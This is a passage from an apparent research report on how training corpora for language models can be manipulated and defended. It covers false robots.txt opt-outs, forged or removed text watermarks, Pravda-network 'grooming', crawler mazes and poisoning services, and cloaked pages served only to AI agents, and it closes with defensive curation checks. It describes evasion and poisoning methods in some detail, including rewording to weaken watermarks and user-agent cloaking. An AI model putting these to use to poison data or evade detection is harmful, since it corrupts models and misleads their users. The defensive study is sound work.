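When Jovanović and colleagues published their attack, they knew of no company that watermarked its chatbot's text. Several now do. Anthropic says that nearly all of its current Claude models watermark their text worldwide. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system, textGrain, covers ChatGPT and Codex in the EU and is optional for API customers elsewhere.

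Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's text watermark. This version differs from the designs that Jovanović and colleagues attacked. The model keeps its normal word probabilities, and a key replaces the random number that would otherwise decide between plausible words. The success rates above don't transfer directly to this method.

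These watermarks are weakest where a model has little choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, in which only one word can come next. Drug names and doses also leave little choice, so a page of dosing tables would carry a weaker signal than an essay of the same length.

Editing weakens the signal further. Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80 per cent of 200-token passages at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, but only 17 per cent once a quarter of the words have changed. An adversary can make edits on that scale without stealing anything. Many removal tools are less effective than ordinary rewriting. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reports that they often strip only metadata or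 hidden characters, neither of which holds the text watermark.

Honest use can also put a watermark on human work. If Claude only corrects a page's grammar, it chooses so few words that the mark may be undetectable. When it translates a page, it chooses every word, so the mark is as strong as in text it wrote from scratch. If the hospital's pharmacists wrote their advice in English and had Claude translate it into Slovak, a filter that removed marked pages would drop the Slovak version. Filtering on watermarks could therefore remove some of the most reliable text in smaller languages, since organisations in the countries where they are spoken often translate material from elsewhere.

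### Detectors that work without a mark

Other detectors judge whether text resembles a model's writing, using clues such as favourite phrases and predictable wording, so they are useful even when the text carries no mark. But the early ones treated some groups very unfairly. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classified 61 per cent of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

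The researchers attributed this to perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict. People writing in a second language tend to use common words in predictable ways, and many of the detectors treated predictable text as a sign of AI. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the false-positive rate fell to about 12 per cent, so the detectors were more likely to call the essays human after an AI system had edited them.

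Some newer commercial detectors make far fewer errors. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were near zero on medium-length and long passages, while an older open-source detector flagged a large share of human text as AI-generated. Error rates measured on clean samples of English prose may not hold for web pages that mix several authors, menus and quotations. An adversary can also test its pages on a public detector before publishing them.

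### What a filter removes

Even a fairly accurate detector removes a noticeable amount of human text when most pages are human. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 pages in a pool are AI-made, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human pages. It removes 2,700 AI pages and 350 human ones, so about 11 per cent of the removed pages are human.

The table also includes two attacks. In the first, an adversary gets false marks onto 10 per cent of the human pages, and the filter removes all of those pages. In the second, half of the AI pages that the detector would have caught lose their marks and pass through the filter.

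| Situation | Human pages removed | AI pages removed | Human share of removals | AI share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 350 | 2,700 | 11% | 4% |
| False marks on human pages | 1,015 | 2,700 | 27% | 5% |
| Marks missing from AI pages | 350 | 1,350 | 21% | 20% |
| Both | 1,015 | 1,350 | 43% | 22% |

False marks nearly triple the loss of human text but hardly affect how much AI text gets through, so a developer who checked only the finished corpus for AI text would probably not notice the attack. Missing marks raise the AI share of the corpus almost fivefold, which the same check could reveal if it didn't rely on marks.

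With a stricter threshold, the filter removes less human text by mistake. If all 3,000 AI pages carried OpenAI's watermark and the published rates for 200-token passages applied, the filter would remove 2,400 AI pages and 70 human ones, making 3 per cent of its removals human. If publishers had changed a quarter of the words in the AI pages, the filter would remove only 510 of them, and the human share of removals would rise to 12 per cent. The 1 per cent false-positive rate does not protect against forgery, however, because it applies to human text that nobody has tried to pass off as AI output.

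Most adversaries could come nowhere near marking 10 per cent of the web's human-written pages as AI-generated. A large platform could mark many pages unintentionally if it translated or converted its customers' content with an AI tool by default, much as Shoptet's template opted thousands of shops out of training. On a narrow topic, a few false marks could be enough to affect what a model learns.

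### Labelling laws and access to detectors

Legal duties have made AI marks much more common. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that the duty began on 2 August 2026, and that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July.

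The rules leave plenty of AI text unmarked. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, signatories need not watermark text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), a threshold the code's drafters discussed with major providers. The comments in Graf and colleagues' study of planted text averaged about 50 tokens, so an AI tool could generate them without a watermark and still comply. A separate duty to label AI text on matters of public interest doesn't apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

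China's labelling rules have been in force since 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users whether content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI output. The rules also forbid people to maliciously remove, alter or forge labels, but this ban does little to help a curator find forged ones.

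More marks won't help a curator who can't detect them. Each company's text watermark needs its own key, and Anthropic says that its key can't identify text from another company's model. According to the law firm PLMJ, the EU code lets only specialists use watermark detection for free-form text. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and for some businesses that must check their own Claude output. Anthropic's examples of users don't include companies that want to clean a training corpus. OpenAI is also starting access with researchers, according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with "significant limitations". Images and audio are easier to check, because OpenAI offers developers an API that looks for its marks in both.

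No large developer appears to have said publicly that it filters training data by watermarks or Content Credentials. A company that holds the key to its own watermark could remove its own models' text without anyone else's permission, and may already do so privately. To make that company discard a page, an adversary would then have to forge that company's mark, since forging a competitor's mark would have no effect.

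## Cases from the live web

There appears to be no documented case of an attacker setting a false opt-out, or forging an AI-content mark, to change what a model learned. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a false opt-out doesn't change a site's visible pages and developers rarely publish lists of the sites they left out. Researchers who trace opt-outs, as Lawenda did, have looked for the company whose software wrote each one but haven't tested for malice.

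Several real episodes come close to this kind of misuse. In some, a signal or legal notice hid good material, but nobody was trying to influence a model. In others, someone wanted to influence models but didn't need a false signal to do it.

### Old pages hidden by new owners

The Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine, used to apply a site's current robots.txt file to every copy of the site it had saved. When a business closed and its domain lapsed, the next owner often parked the domain and blocked search engines with a robots.txt file. The Wayback Machine then stopped showing all saved copies of the earlier site. The Internet Archive's *Robots.txt meant for search engines don’t work well for web archives* (2017) reports almost daily inquiries and complaints about such sites.

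One commenter on the post could no longer see their own old website because a cybersquatter had bought the domain. Another had let a domain expire and lost access to material he had created. A third pointed out that an intruder who put a robots.txt file on a hacked site would hide its history in the same way. This third comment described the same false refusal as the hospital example, six years before OpenAI announced GPTBot.

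A few months earlier, the Archive had stopped consulting robots.txt for US government and military sites without causing problems, and it now planned to do the same more widely. Owners could still email to ask for their pages to be removed. Mark Graham, who wrote the post, said that staff read every message, so a person could question a removal request instead of software applying it automatically.

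The blog inkdroid (2017) objected that the Archive should not abandon the idea of a contract with publishers, many of whom have far less power than a government. A commenter whose sites disallowed archiving was angry that old copies might become public. Others suggested the narrower fix of following the robots.txt file in force when the crawler collected the page. This would have restored the parked sites' histories without overriding anyone who had refused at the time. The IETF drafts now treat training preferences in much the same way. The Apertus team's retroactive rule has the same weakness as the Archive's old one.

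The new owners had an ordinary reason for their files, and nothing suggests that they wanted to hide the earlier sites. Nobody measured whether this affected models. The Archive had only hidden the copies, so it could show them again, but a developer who finds a false refusal after training has to train the model further to add the material it missed.

### False copyright notices

Copyright complaints are a precedent with clearer evidence of deliberate misuse. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a search engine that promptly removes a link after a valid notice is protected from liability for the infringement. Search engines receive far too many notices to investigate who owns each text, so removing the link is usually the safe choice. An AI developer has a similar reason to honor a doubtful opt-out.

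Some people exploit this by reposting an article under a false, earlier date and then reporting the original as the copy. Others claim to own things they don't. In November 2023 Google sued a group that it believed was in Vietnam, alleging that its members had used at least 65 accounts to send thousands of false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. Google said they were trying to remove their business competitors' sites from its search results. The case has no known connection to AI training.

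The copyright procedure has safeguards that robots.txt lacks. The sender must give a name and declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner. The accused site can send a counter-notice, and can sue over a knowing misrepresentation. Google also passes many notices to Lumen, a public database where researchers have found patterns of abuse. People still misuse the procedure. Someone who adds a false line to robots.txt doesn't have to give a name, the site's owner isn't notified, and no public register records the change, so a campaign of false entries would be easier to run and harder to discover.

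### The Pravda network

For inclusion, the nearest case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open multilingual model, reports that the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network produces no original reporting and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

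The argument that the network deliberately targets chatbots rests partly on its small readership. The Decoder cites an estimate of under 1,000 daily visitors for one of the sites, though a site can also have few readers because it is bad at attracting them. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots, a tactic now called LLM grooming. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes a talk that John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, gave to Russian officials that January. He told them that by pushing Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan isn't known to run the network, so his talk shows that propagandists had the idea but doesn't establish what the network's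 operators wanted.

The network makes itself easy to crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, attributes the network's presence in Common Crawl partly to its robots.txt file and its sitemap, a list of addresses that helps crawlers find every article. This is the closest thing on record to a hostile party using a signal like robots.txt to get into training data. But the network really does allow crawling, and a site with no robots.txt file would have been just as open, so the sitemap probably mattered more.

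Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each of its releases contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if one release held all 40,000, they would make up 0.002 per cent of it. DFRLab concludes that the articles will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. It cites the 250-document result, which concerned a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, not a change in what the model states as fact.

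DFRLab couldn't test the effect directly. It used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, in a version without chatbot training. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of a known article and checked whether it could supply the rest. Its training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so they tried material from other operations:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
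|---|---|---|
| Article by the Russian state outlet RT on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Nearly word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", part of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No text reproduced |
| Pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Empty shells, because the text loads by JavaScript | No text reproduced |
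| Chinese state television press release carried by Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Nearly word for word |

Doppelgänger's pages reached the archive but left no trace that the test could find. Glassbridge's pages failed because of the template a web designer chose. If a model reproduces an article, the article was probably in its training data, perhaps many times, but the model can repeat a claim without endorsing it.

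The network's notoriety also makes its sites easier to remove. TildeOpen's developers filtered them out, along with domains under EU sanctions. Filtering by domain doesn't remove text that has moved to other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, in 44 languages. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported such a narrative, because mainstream sites carried these narratives too.

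### Grooming or missing sources

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, brought the network wide attention in March 2025. Its researchers Sadeghi and Blachez asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories and reported that they repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. According to The Decoder's breakdown, the chatbots identified the story as disinformation in another 48 per cent of answers and gave no clear verdict in the rest. Alongside the audit, NewsGuard launched a service to protect AI companies from such operations, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem but doesn't make its figures wrong.

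Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard hadn't released its full set of prompts, had chosen obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and hadn't separated answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it. The Decoder's breakdown does separate the two, but outsiders can't check how well it does so without the prompts and coding rules.

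They then ran their own test on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They put 13 prompts to each chatbot four times from each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support the claim.

Of those 34 citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's questions and 20 from the researchers' own questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered. Questions about claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked drew none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude from this pattern that chatbots cite the network mainly in data voids, topics on which a search finds few good sources. They reason that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

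That inference is reasonable for the chatbots' sources but supports fewer conclusions about anyone's intentions. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids whether or not it targets them, and filling them may be how grooming works. The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could target voids, but they doubt that this one does because it translates both popular and obscure stories. Both teams also tested chatbots that search the web as they answer, so neither could tell whether a false claim came from training data or from a page the chatbot had just read.

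Later tests have mostly supported the idea that gaps in coverage matter. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not, Mistral Large gave answers ranging from a denial to a flat yes. Euronews (2026) reports that the think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group, collecting 3,000 answers. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) gives the results.

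| Test | Questions about | Answers that repeated or supported the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False stories spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | A mixture of famous and obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Lurid claims from one organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

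The rates aren't directly comparable. GDI counted any answer that repeated a claim, even if the answer then cast doubt on it. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 per cent of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20 per cent for Mistral. Still, the choice of questions seems to explain much of the spread in rates. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* found that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, while some search engines' AI summaries warranted more caution.

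GDI also tested blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. These sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim differed little (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), although the sample is too small to rule out a real effect.

None of this shows that the Pravda network has changed a model through training. Carl Miller, a co-author of the Demos report, also distinguishes changing a model from poisoning live search, which he says in *AI Manipulation* works "without touching the model at all".

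### State media in training data

There is much stronger evidence that government-controlled text has reached models through training, but no evidence that this was intended. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and about 199,000 articles from a party education app. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a training corpus derived from Common Crawl, for long passages with the same wording as these articles.

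About 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news domains. The rest had spread to other sites, where a refusal or a blocklist for the original source wouldn't apply to them.

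Next, the researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from this material. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the corpus. Messing, a co-author, has since reported substantially higher rates for newer models.

To test the effect, Waight and colleagues continued training Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and from the same dates had a weaker effect, so the official wording seems to matter.

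The researchers couldn't retrain a commercial model, so they compared answers in two languages. Research assistants who read unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers judged the one prompted in Chinese more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time when the question was about China, and about half the time when it wasn't. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their borders, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language when the press there was less free. Waight and colleagues accept that each comparison has other possible explanations, such as a model picking up the views of people who write in that language. The training experiment still makes state media the most likely cause of at least part of the difference.

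Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. Governments wrote for their own citizens and left the text free to read, while many independent publishers put up paywalls or went to court to keep AI companies away. The researchers worry that governments will now try to influence models deliberately.

Opt-outs could widen the gaps that make this possible, because reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. If only two or three reputable outlets have covered a subject and all of them refuse, a developer who obeys gets none of their coverage, and an adversary only has to publish something to fill the gap. This wouldn't explain GDI's results, because its questions concerned topics with little or no mainstream coverage to withhold. The effect also depends on which crawler the outlets refuse, since a site can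 keep its articles out of training and still let a chatbot find them by search. But an adversary could use a false refusal on a thinly covered subject to create a data void instead of having to find one.

### Traps for crawlers that ignore refusals

An exclusion attack deprives developers who obey opt-outs of data, whereas some website owners set traps that harm crawlers that disobey them. An owner lists a directory as forbidden in robots.txt and fills it with worthless pages, which crawlers that respect the file never visit.

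In January 2025, an anonymous programmer released Nepenthes, a program named after a carnivorous plant. It generates an endless maze of linked pages and responds slowly to waste crawlers' time. Site owners can also fill the pages with random text in the hope of damaging a model. The programmer built it because he was angry at crawlers that ignored owners' wishes and strained their servers. He warns that the program can't distinguish AI crawlers from search engine crawlers, so a site that uses it may vanish from search results. The owner also pays for the computing that keeps the maze running.

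Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, announced in March 2025, is meant to delay and identify misbehaving crawlers. When Cloudflare detects one on a customer's site, it can add hidden links to AI-generated pages. The company argued that blocking a crawler only prompts its operator to change tactics. A visitor who follows several of the links is almost certainly a machine, which helps Cloudflare recognise crawlers. Cloudflare bases the pages on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, so its designers were not trying to poison models, but a curator may still want to remove the pages because they are machine-generated.

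Poison Fountain's anonymous operators want to do damage. They describe machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and ask website owners to pass the service's corrupted text and code to crawlers. Before the service existed, *How to block AI crawlers with robots.txt*, a guide for site owners, added a section in November 2023 on Nightshade, a tool that alters images so that models trained on them confuse dogs with cats, for example. The guide calls poisoning a "more aggressive" approach and asks readers to consider whether something so potentially damaging fits their ethics. A poisoned model would also give wrong answers to people who had no part in collecting its data.

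How much a trap encourages developers to obey opt-outs depends on their filters. Suppose 100 sites with 100 pages each refuse a crawler, and five of them also run mazes. A crawler that ignores the refusals collects 10,000 real pages and, if it takes 2,000 pages from each maze before leaving, 10,000 worthless ones. At the rates that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured for FineWeb's filters, about 900 of the real pages and 300 of the maze pages would survive. A quarter of the pages the developer kept would be junk, which might not be enough to make it obey the refusals.

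A trap can catch crawlers that follow robots.txt as well as those that ignore it. Common Crawl follows robots.txt but still archived pages from Poison Fountain, whose robots.txt file, like its pages, is generated text. Such traps may harm small developers who rely on public archives more than large companies with their own crawlers and better filters.

### Pages that only AI agents see

Serving a maze to suspected crawlers and ordinary pages to everyone else is a form of cloaking, and the same method can deliver false information. In October 2025, researchers at the security company SPLX built a website for an invented designer. The server checked only the user-agent name sent by each visitor's software. It showed people a normal portfolio but sent AI agents from OpenAI and Perplexity a page that portrayed her as a saboteur, and the agents repeated what they had read.

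The researchers were demonstrating a weakness, and they affected only the answers the agents gave at the time. A training crawler that announces its name would be vulnerable to the same trick, and the false page would then stay in the stored crawl. Crawlers announce their names so that site owners can refuse them individually, so a developer that hid the name would weaken the opt-outs it has promised to respect.

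## What defensive curation would need

A developer who suspects that some opt-outs are false can't ignore them all, because most are genuine and developers in the EU have a legal duty to respect them. A more workable rule is to use opt-outs only to decide whether a page may be used. Under this rule, neither the presence nor the absence of an opt-out counts as evidence of the page's quality or trustworthiness.

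### Permission and trust

The first half of this rule gives up some real information because an adversary could easily manipulate it. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, so a developer could give lower scores to sites that allow them. But an owner who knew about the scoring could easily refuse some crawler that the developer doesn't use, and would look more respectable while staying in the corpus. The scoring would also penalize honest publishers who want everyone to read them. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds for medical or technical pages.

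The second half is easier to accept than to follow, because developers can give open pages credit by accident. If a developer trains a quality classifier using examples of good writing only from open sites, it may learn to score pages higher for whatever those sites have in common. Existing filters are also a weak test of quality, since FineWeb's filters kept more of Poison Fountain's faulty text than of the genuine documentation it imitates.

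Deduplication similarly fails to catch the copyist's altered version of the hospital's page, which looks original once the hospital's page is gone. If the hospital refuses training but allows crawling, as it would with the shared training token, the developer can partly fix this, because it still holds the hospital's page and can compare other pages with it. It could drop every near-copy, or only the copies in which the doses differ. Keller and Thomson's definition of AI training excludes models that only classify or score, so this check wouldn't breach a `train-ai=n` preference. It might breach a broader reservation under EU law, because Article 4 of the Copyright Directive covers automated analysis of text in general.

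The check could either drop every near-copy or keep the faithful ones. Dropping them all would increase the loss from a false refusal, since republished text seems to have protected Fan and colleagues' models. Keeping the faithful copies would mean training on text whose author may have wanted the refusal to apply everywhere. No published experiment seems to have tried either version.

### If the refusal is false

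The hospital's own pages are still missing, because a developer that obeys a hostile refusal loses the data however carefully it treats everything else. The developer has three ways to get the information back, all of them slow or incomplete.

A developer can buy a licensed copy. *terms.txt*, which proposes a protocol for consent and payment, describes robots.txt as a preference signal that people are trying to use as a licensing system. A licence fits the hospital's case well because the hospital can send its pages directly, bypassing the server the intruder controls. But the seller must own the rights, and a platform that hosts other people's writing often doesn't. Negotiation also favours large publishers and rich developers, so a small clinic may never receive an offer for its site.

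The developer can instead ask the rightholder whether the refusal is real, but it would need a contact that the intruder doesn't control, such as a telephone number from a public register. Lawenda found 45,837 sites with opt-outs in five countries, and at 15 minutes each, checking them would take one person nearly seven years. Many owners wouldn't answer, and the refusals on their sites would still apply.

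Platform defaults are harder still. Lawenda, citing a 2025 decision by a Hamburg appeal court, says the law is unsettled on whether a default counts as the rightholder's own decision. Vendor defaults are common, so the answer affects thousands of sites. Until a court settles the question, a developer who treats defaults as void takes a legal risk on every site that uses one.

The third option is to find the same facts elsewhere. Copyright protects the hospital's wording but not the dose, so the developer is free to get the dose from a regulator's leaflet. (In the EU, a separate right can restrict copying a substantial part of a database.) Using other sources works well for common drugs, but for an unusual one, the other pages may have copied from each other or may not exist.

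### When a signal changed, and who set it

A developer can't investigate every refusal, but it can start with those that appeared suddenly. The records needed to identify them already exist. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* used Common Crawl's periodic releases to reconstruct how robots.txt files had changed since January 2023. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did the same for news sites, using six sets of Internet Archive copies taken four months apart.

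*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) comes closest to the check a developer would run. It compares each publisher's robots.txt file in the month before it blocked AI crawlers with the file in the month after. Of 24 publishers that blocked them, 19 changed nothing else in the file, and the other five made only minor changes. The researchers wanted to rule out other explanations for changes in traffic, but their result also means that a forged opt-out would be hard to spot. Genuine opt-outs also appear suddenly, with little or no other change to the file, so the intruder's line on the hospital's server would look just like them.

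A history therefore narrows the search but doesn't show which refusals are false. Suppose a developer follows 100,000 sites, 2,000 of them add a refusal during the year, and ten of those refusals are false. The developer then has 2,000 sites to check, and only one in 200 has a false refusal. It would have to narrow the list further, for example to sites that supply much of the text on a thinly covered subject. Archives also miss brief changes. If an archive's copies are four months apart, a line that was present for three weeks could appear in neither, so a developer with its own crawler should keep every robots.txt file it reads.

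Histories of robots.txt files would be most useful for a rule like the one behind Apertus, which applied a single reading of those files to 12 years of pages. A developer could obey a new refusal at once for new pages, and remove older pages only after the refusal had lasted several months. Genuine owners would then have to wait longer for their older text to be removed.

Knowing who wrote an opt-out makes it easier to decide whom to ask about it. Lawenda traced most of the Czech opt-outs to Shoptet's template, so asking Shoptet once could establish whether the company meant to release that setting, though not what each merchant wanted. Lawenda suggests that platforms could ask owners to choose when they sign up, which would at least leave a record of a decision.

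He tested part of his template-matching method on 300 sites that a language model had labelled without seeing the classifier's output. In 299 cases, the method and the model agreed on whether the site had opted out. That is a good result for detecting opt-outs, but it doesn't show whether the method can identify who wrote them. The model labelled 43 per cent of the files that the method classed as written for a single site as generated by software. The method would also put an intruder's edit in the same class as the owner's work.

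Wallace's proposed signed grant would let the hospital confirm its wishes in a form that software can check. The developer could check the grant against stored copies of the signing key and the revocation list, without contacting the hospital. Because each grant covers one exact text, correcting one dose on a page would require a new grant. The developer would still have to decide whether to believe that the signer holds the rights, since anyone with a copy of a text can sign a grant for it. Wallace presents the draft as a starting point for discussion and reports no trial.

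### Checking the page that the crawler received

The previous checks concern the signal, but a server can also send the crawler a false page, or a false robots.txt file, while staff and patients see the real one. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes three common ways to do this. The server may look at the name in the request, compare the visitor's network address with a list, or rely on the fact that some crawlers don't run JavaScript. A developer who repeats a request under a different name would expose only the first method. To expose the other two, the developer would need an ordinary home connection and a full browser.

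*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) sorts the differences between what AI agents and humans receive into three forms. The agent may receive a shortened version of the human page, a different page, or the human page with extra text, which can be hidden. A curator loses some useful text when a page is shortened, and the other two forms can introduce false text.

Checking a sample is affordable. If a site cloaks 5 per cent of its pages, the chance that a random sample of n pages includes at least one is

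1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 64 per cent for 20 pages and 95 per cent for 60. It is less useful against someone who alters a single dosing table. It will also raise false alarms, because honest sites vary their pages by country and block unfamiliar visitors. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues fetched robots.txt from seven locations and requested home pages under more than one name, so the technique is practical, although they measured blocked access rather than altered text.

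A check like this also requires the developer to send requests that don't carry its crawler's name. Sending them to pages the owner has closed to the crawler would evade a refusal the developer promised to respect, so the developer should limit the check to robots.txt and pages its crawler may fetch.

Images that change over time call for other defences. Carlini and colleagues recommended that the maintainers of image lists publish a cryptographic hash of each image, so that later downloaders can reject a replacement. Six of the ten datasets in their study now include hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most widely used download tool. The check stops an expired domain's new owner from substituting images, but it also discards many harmless ones. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original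 hashes. Most of the other online images had probably only been resized or recompressed. A more tolerant hash would keep those, but an attacker could craft a poisoned image that matched it.

A hash is no help against a false refusal, which leaves the page as it was. Unpredictable timing might be. For Wikipedia, where editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, Carlini and colleagues calculated the effect of copying articles in random order over 24 hours. An attacker would no longer know when to edit, and the share of articles protected would be

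1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90 per cent

Wikipedia could also hold back each snapshot and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. One estimate is that extending the delay from five minutes to a day would let editors catch 90 per cent of bad edits instead of 50, leaving a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot. Both percentages come from past edit records, not a live trial. Articles with little activity and small language editions would benefit less because fewer people check them.

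A developer could treat robots.txt the same way, by reading it at several random times and returning later to any site that had removed its refusal. The developer would still obey a refusal while it was in place, but one that lasted ten minutes would delay the crawl rather than exclude a year's pages. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The open web has no trusted editors whose corrections a curator could wait for. For general crawls, Carlini and colleagues suggest believing a claim only if it appears on many different sites, but they leave the details to later work. Opt-outs can make this test reject true claims. A correct drug dose, for example, may fail because the reliable sites that would have confirmed it have opted out.

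### Limits on operators and on AI marks

Curators could also limit how much any one source contributes. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, treating comments separately from the main text, and flagging pages that gained comments between crawls. They tested none of these. A limit on each operator would go further, but the unusual drug with 20 pages on the web shows why that would be difficult.

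Suppose two reference sites hold 16 good pages, two other sites hold one each, and the copyist has two bad ones. The developer allows each operator at most three pages on the topic.

| Situation | No limit | Three pages per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Copyist has 2 pages | 18 good, 2 bad (10% bad) | 8 good, 2 bad (20% bad) |
| Copyist has 18 pages on one site | 18 good, 18 bad (50% bad) | 8 good, 3 bad (27% bad) |
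| Copyist spreads 18 pages over 18 apparently separate sites | 18 good, 18 bad (50% bad) | 8 good, 18 bad (69% bad) |

The limit works against a careless adversary but does harm in the other two cases. It depends on how well the developer can tell that 18 sites have one owner, and the Pravda network already has more than 190 sites. A developer could exempt sites it had checked by hand, but it would then be relying more on the checking than on the limit.

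Developers should be similarly cautious with AI-content marks, treating a mark as one piece of evidence about a page and a missing mark as no evidence. Suppose a pool has 10,000 pages, of which 3,000 are AI-made. A label appears on 80 per cent of the AI pages. An adversary has added it to a tenth of the human pages, and it appears by mistake on 1 per cent of the other human pages. A developer who drops every labelled page removes 2,400 AI pages and 763 human ones. Now suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI text and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human text. If the developer drops only the labelled pages that the detector also flags, it removes 2,160 AI pages and about 38 human ones.

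That calculation assumes the label and the detector make unrelated mistakes. This is reasonable for a false caption on an exact copy, because a human still wrote the words. It fails for a forged text watermark, because the forger has to reword the page with a language model, and the detector may then be right to flag it. The developer should also judge each copy separately, so that a false label on a throwaway site can't remove the hospital's original.

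### An audit of one topic

These checks may still miss a false refusal, and honest refusals change the corpus too. A developer therefore needs to audit what it has lost by comparing the pages available on a topic before and after refusals, sorted by the quality of their source. The "before" list should come from a domain registry, a professional directory or the developer's own earlier crawls rather than from Common Crawl, which misses about a third of Slovak opt-outs. If a site refuses all crawling, the developer may know only its address and reputation, but it can still count the site.

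Take an invented example, 1,000 pages on the doses of heart drugs:

| Source | Pages before | Pages after | Share before | Share after | Weight that restores the old share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and regulators | 200 | 40 | 20% | 6.6% | 3.05 |
| Medical publishers | 300 | 120 | 30% | 19.7% | 1.53 |
| Shops and forums | 400 | 360 | 40% | 59.0% | 0.68 |
| Sites rated unreliable | 100 | 90 | 10% | 14.8% | 0.68 |

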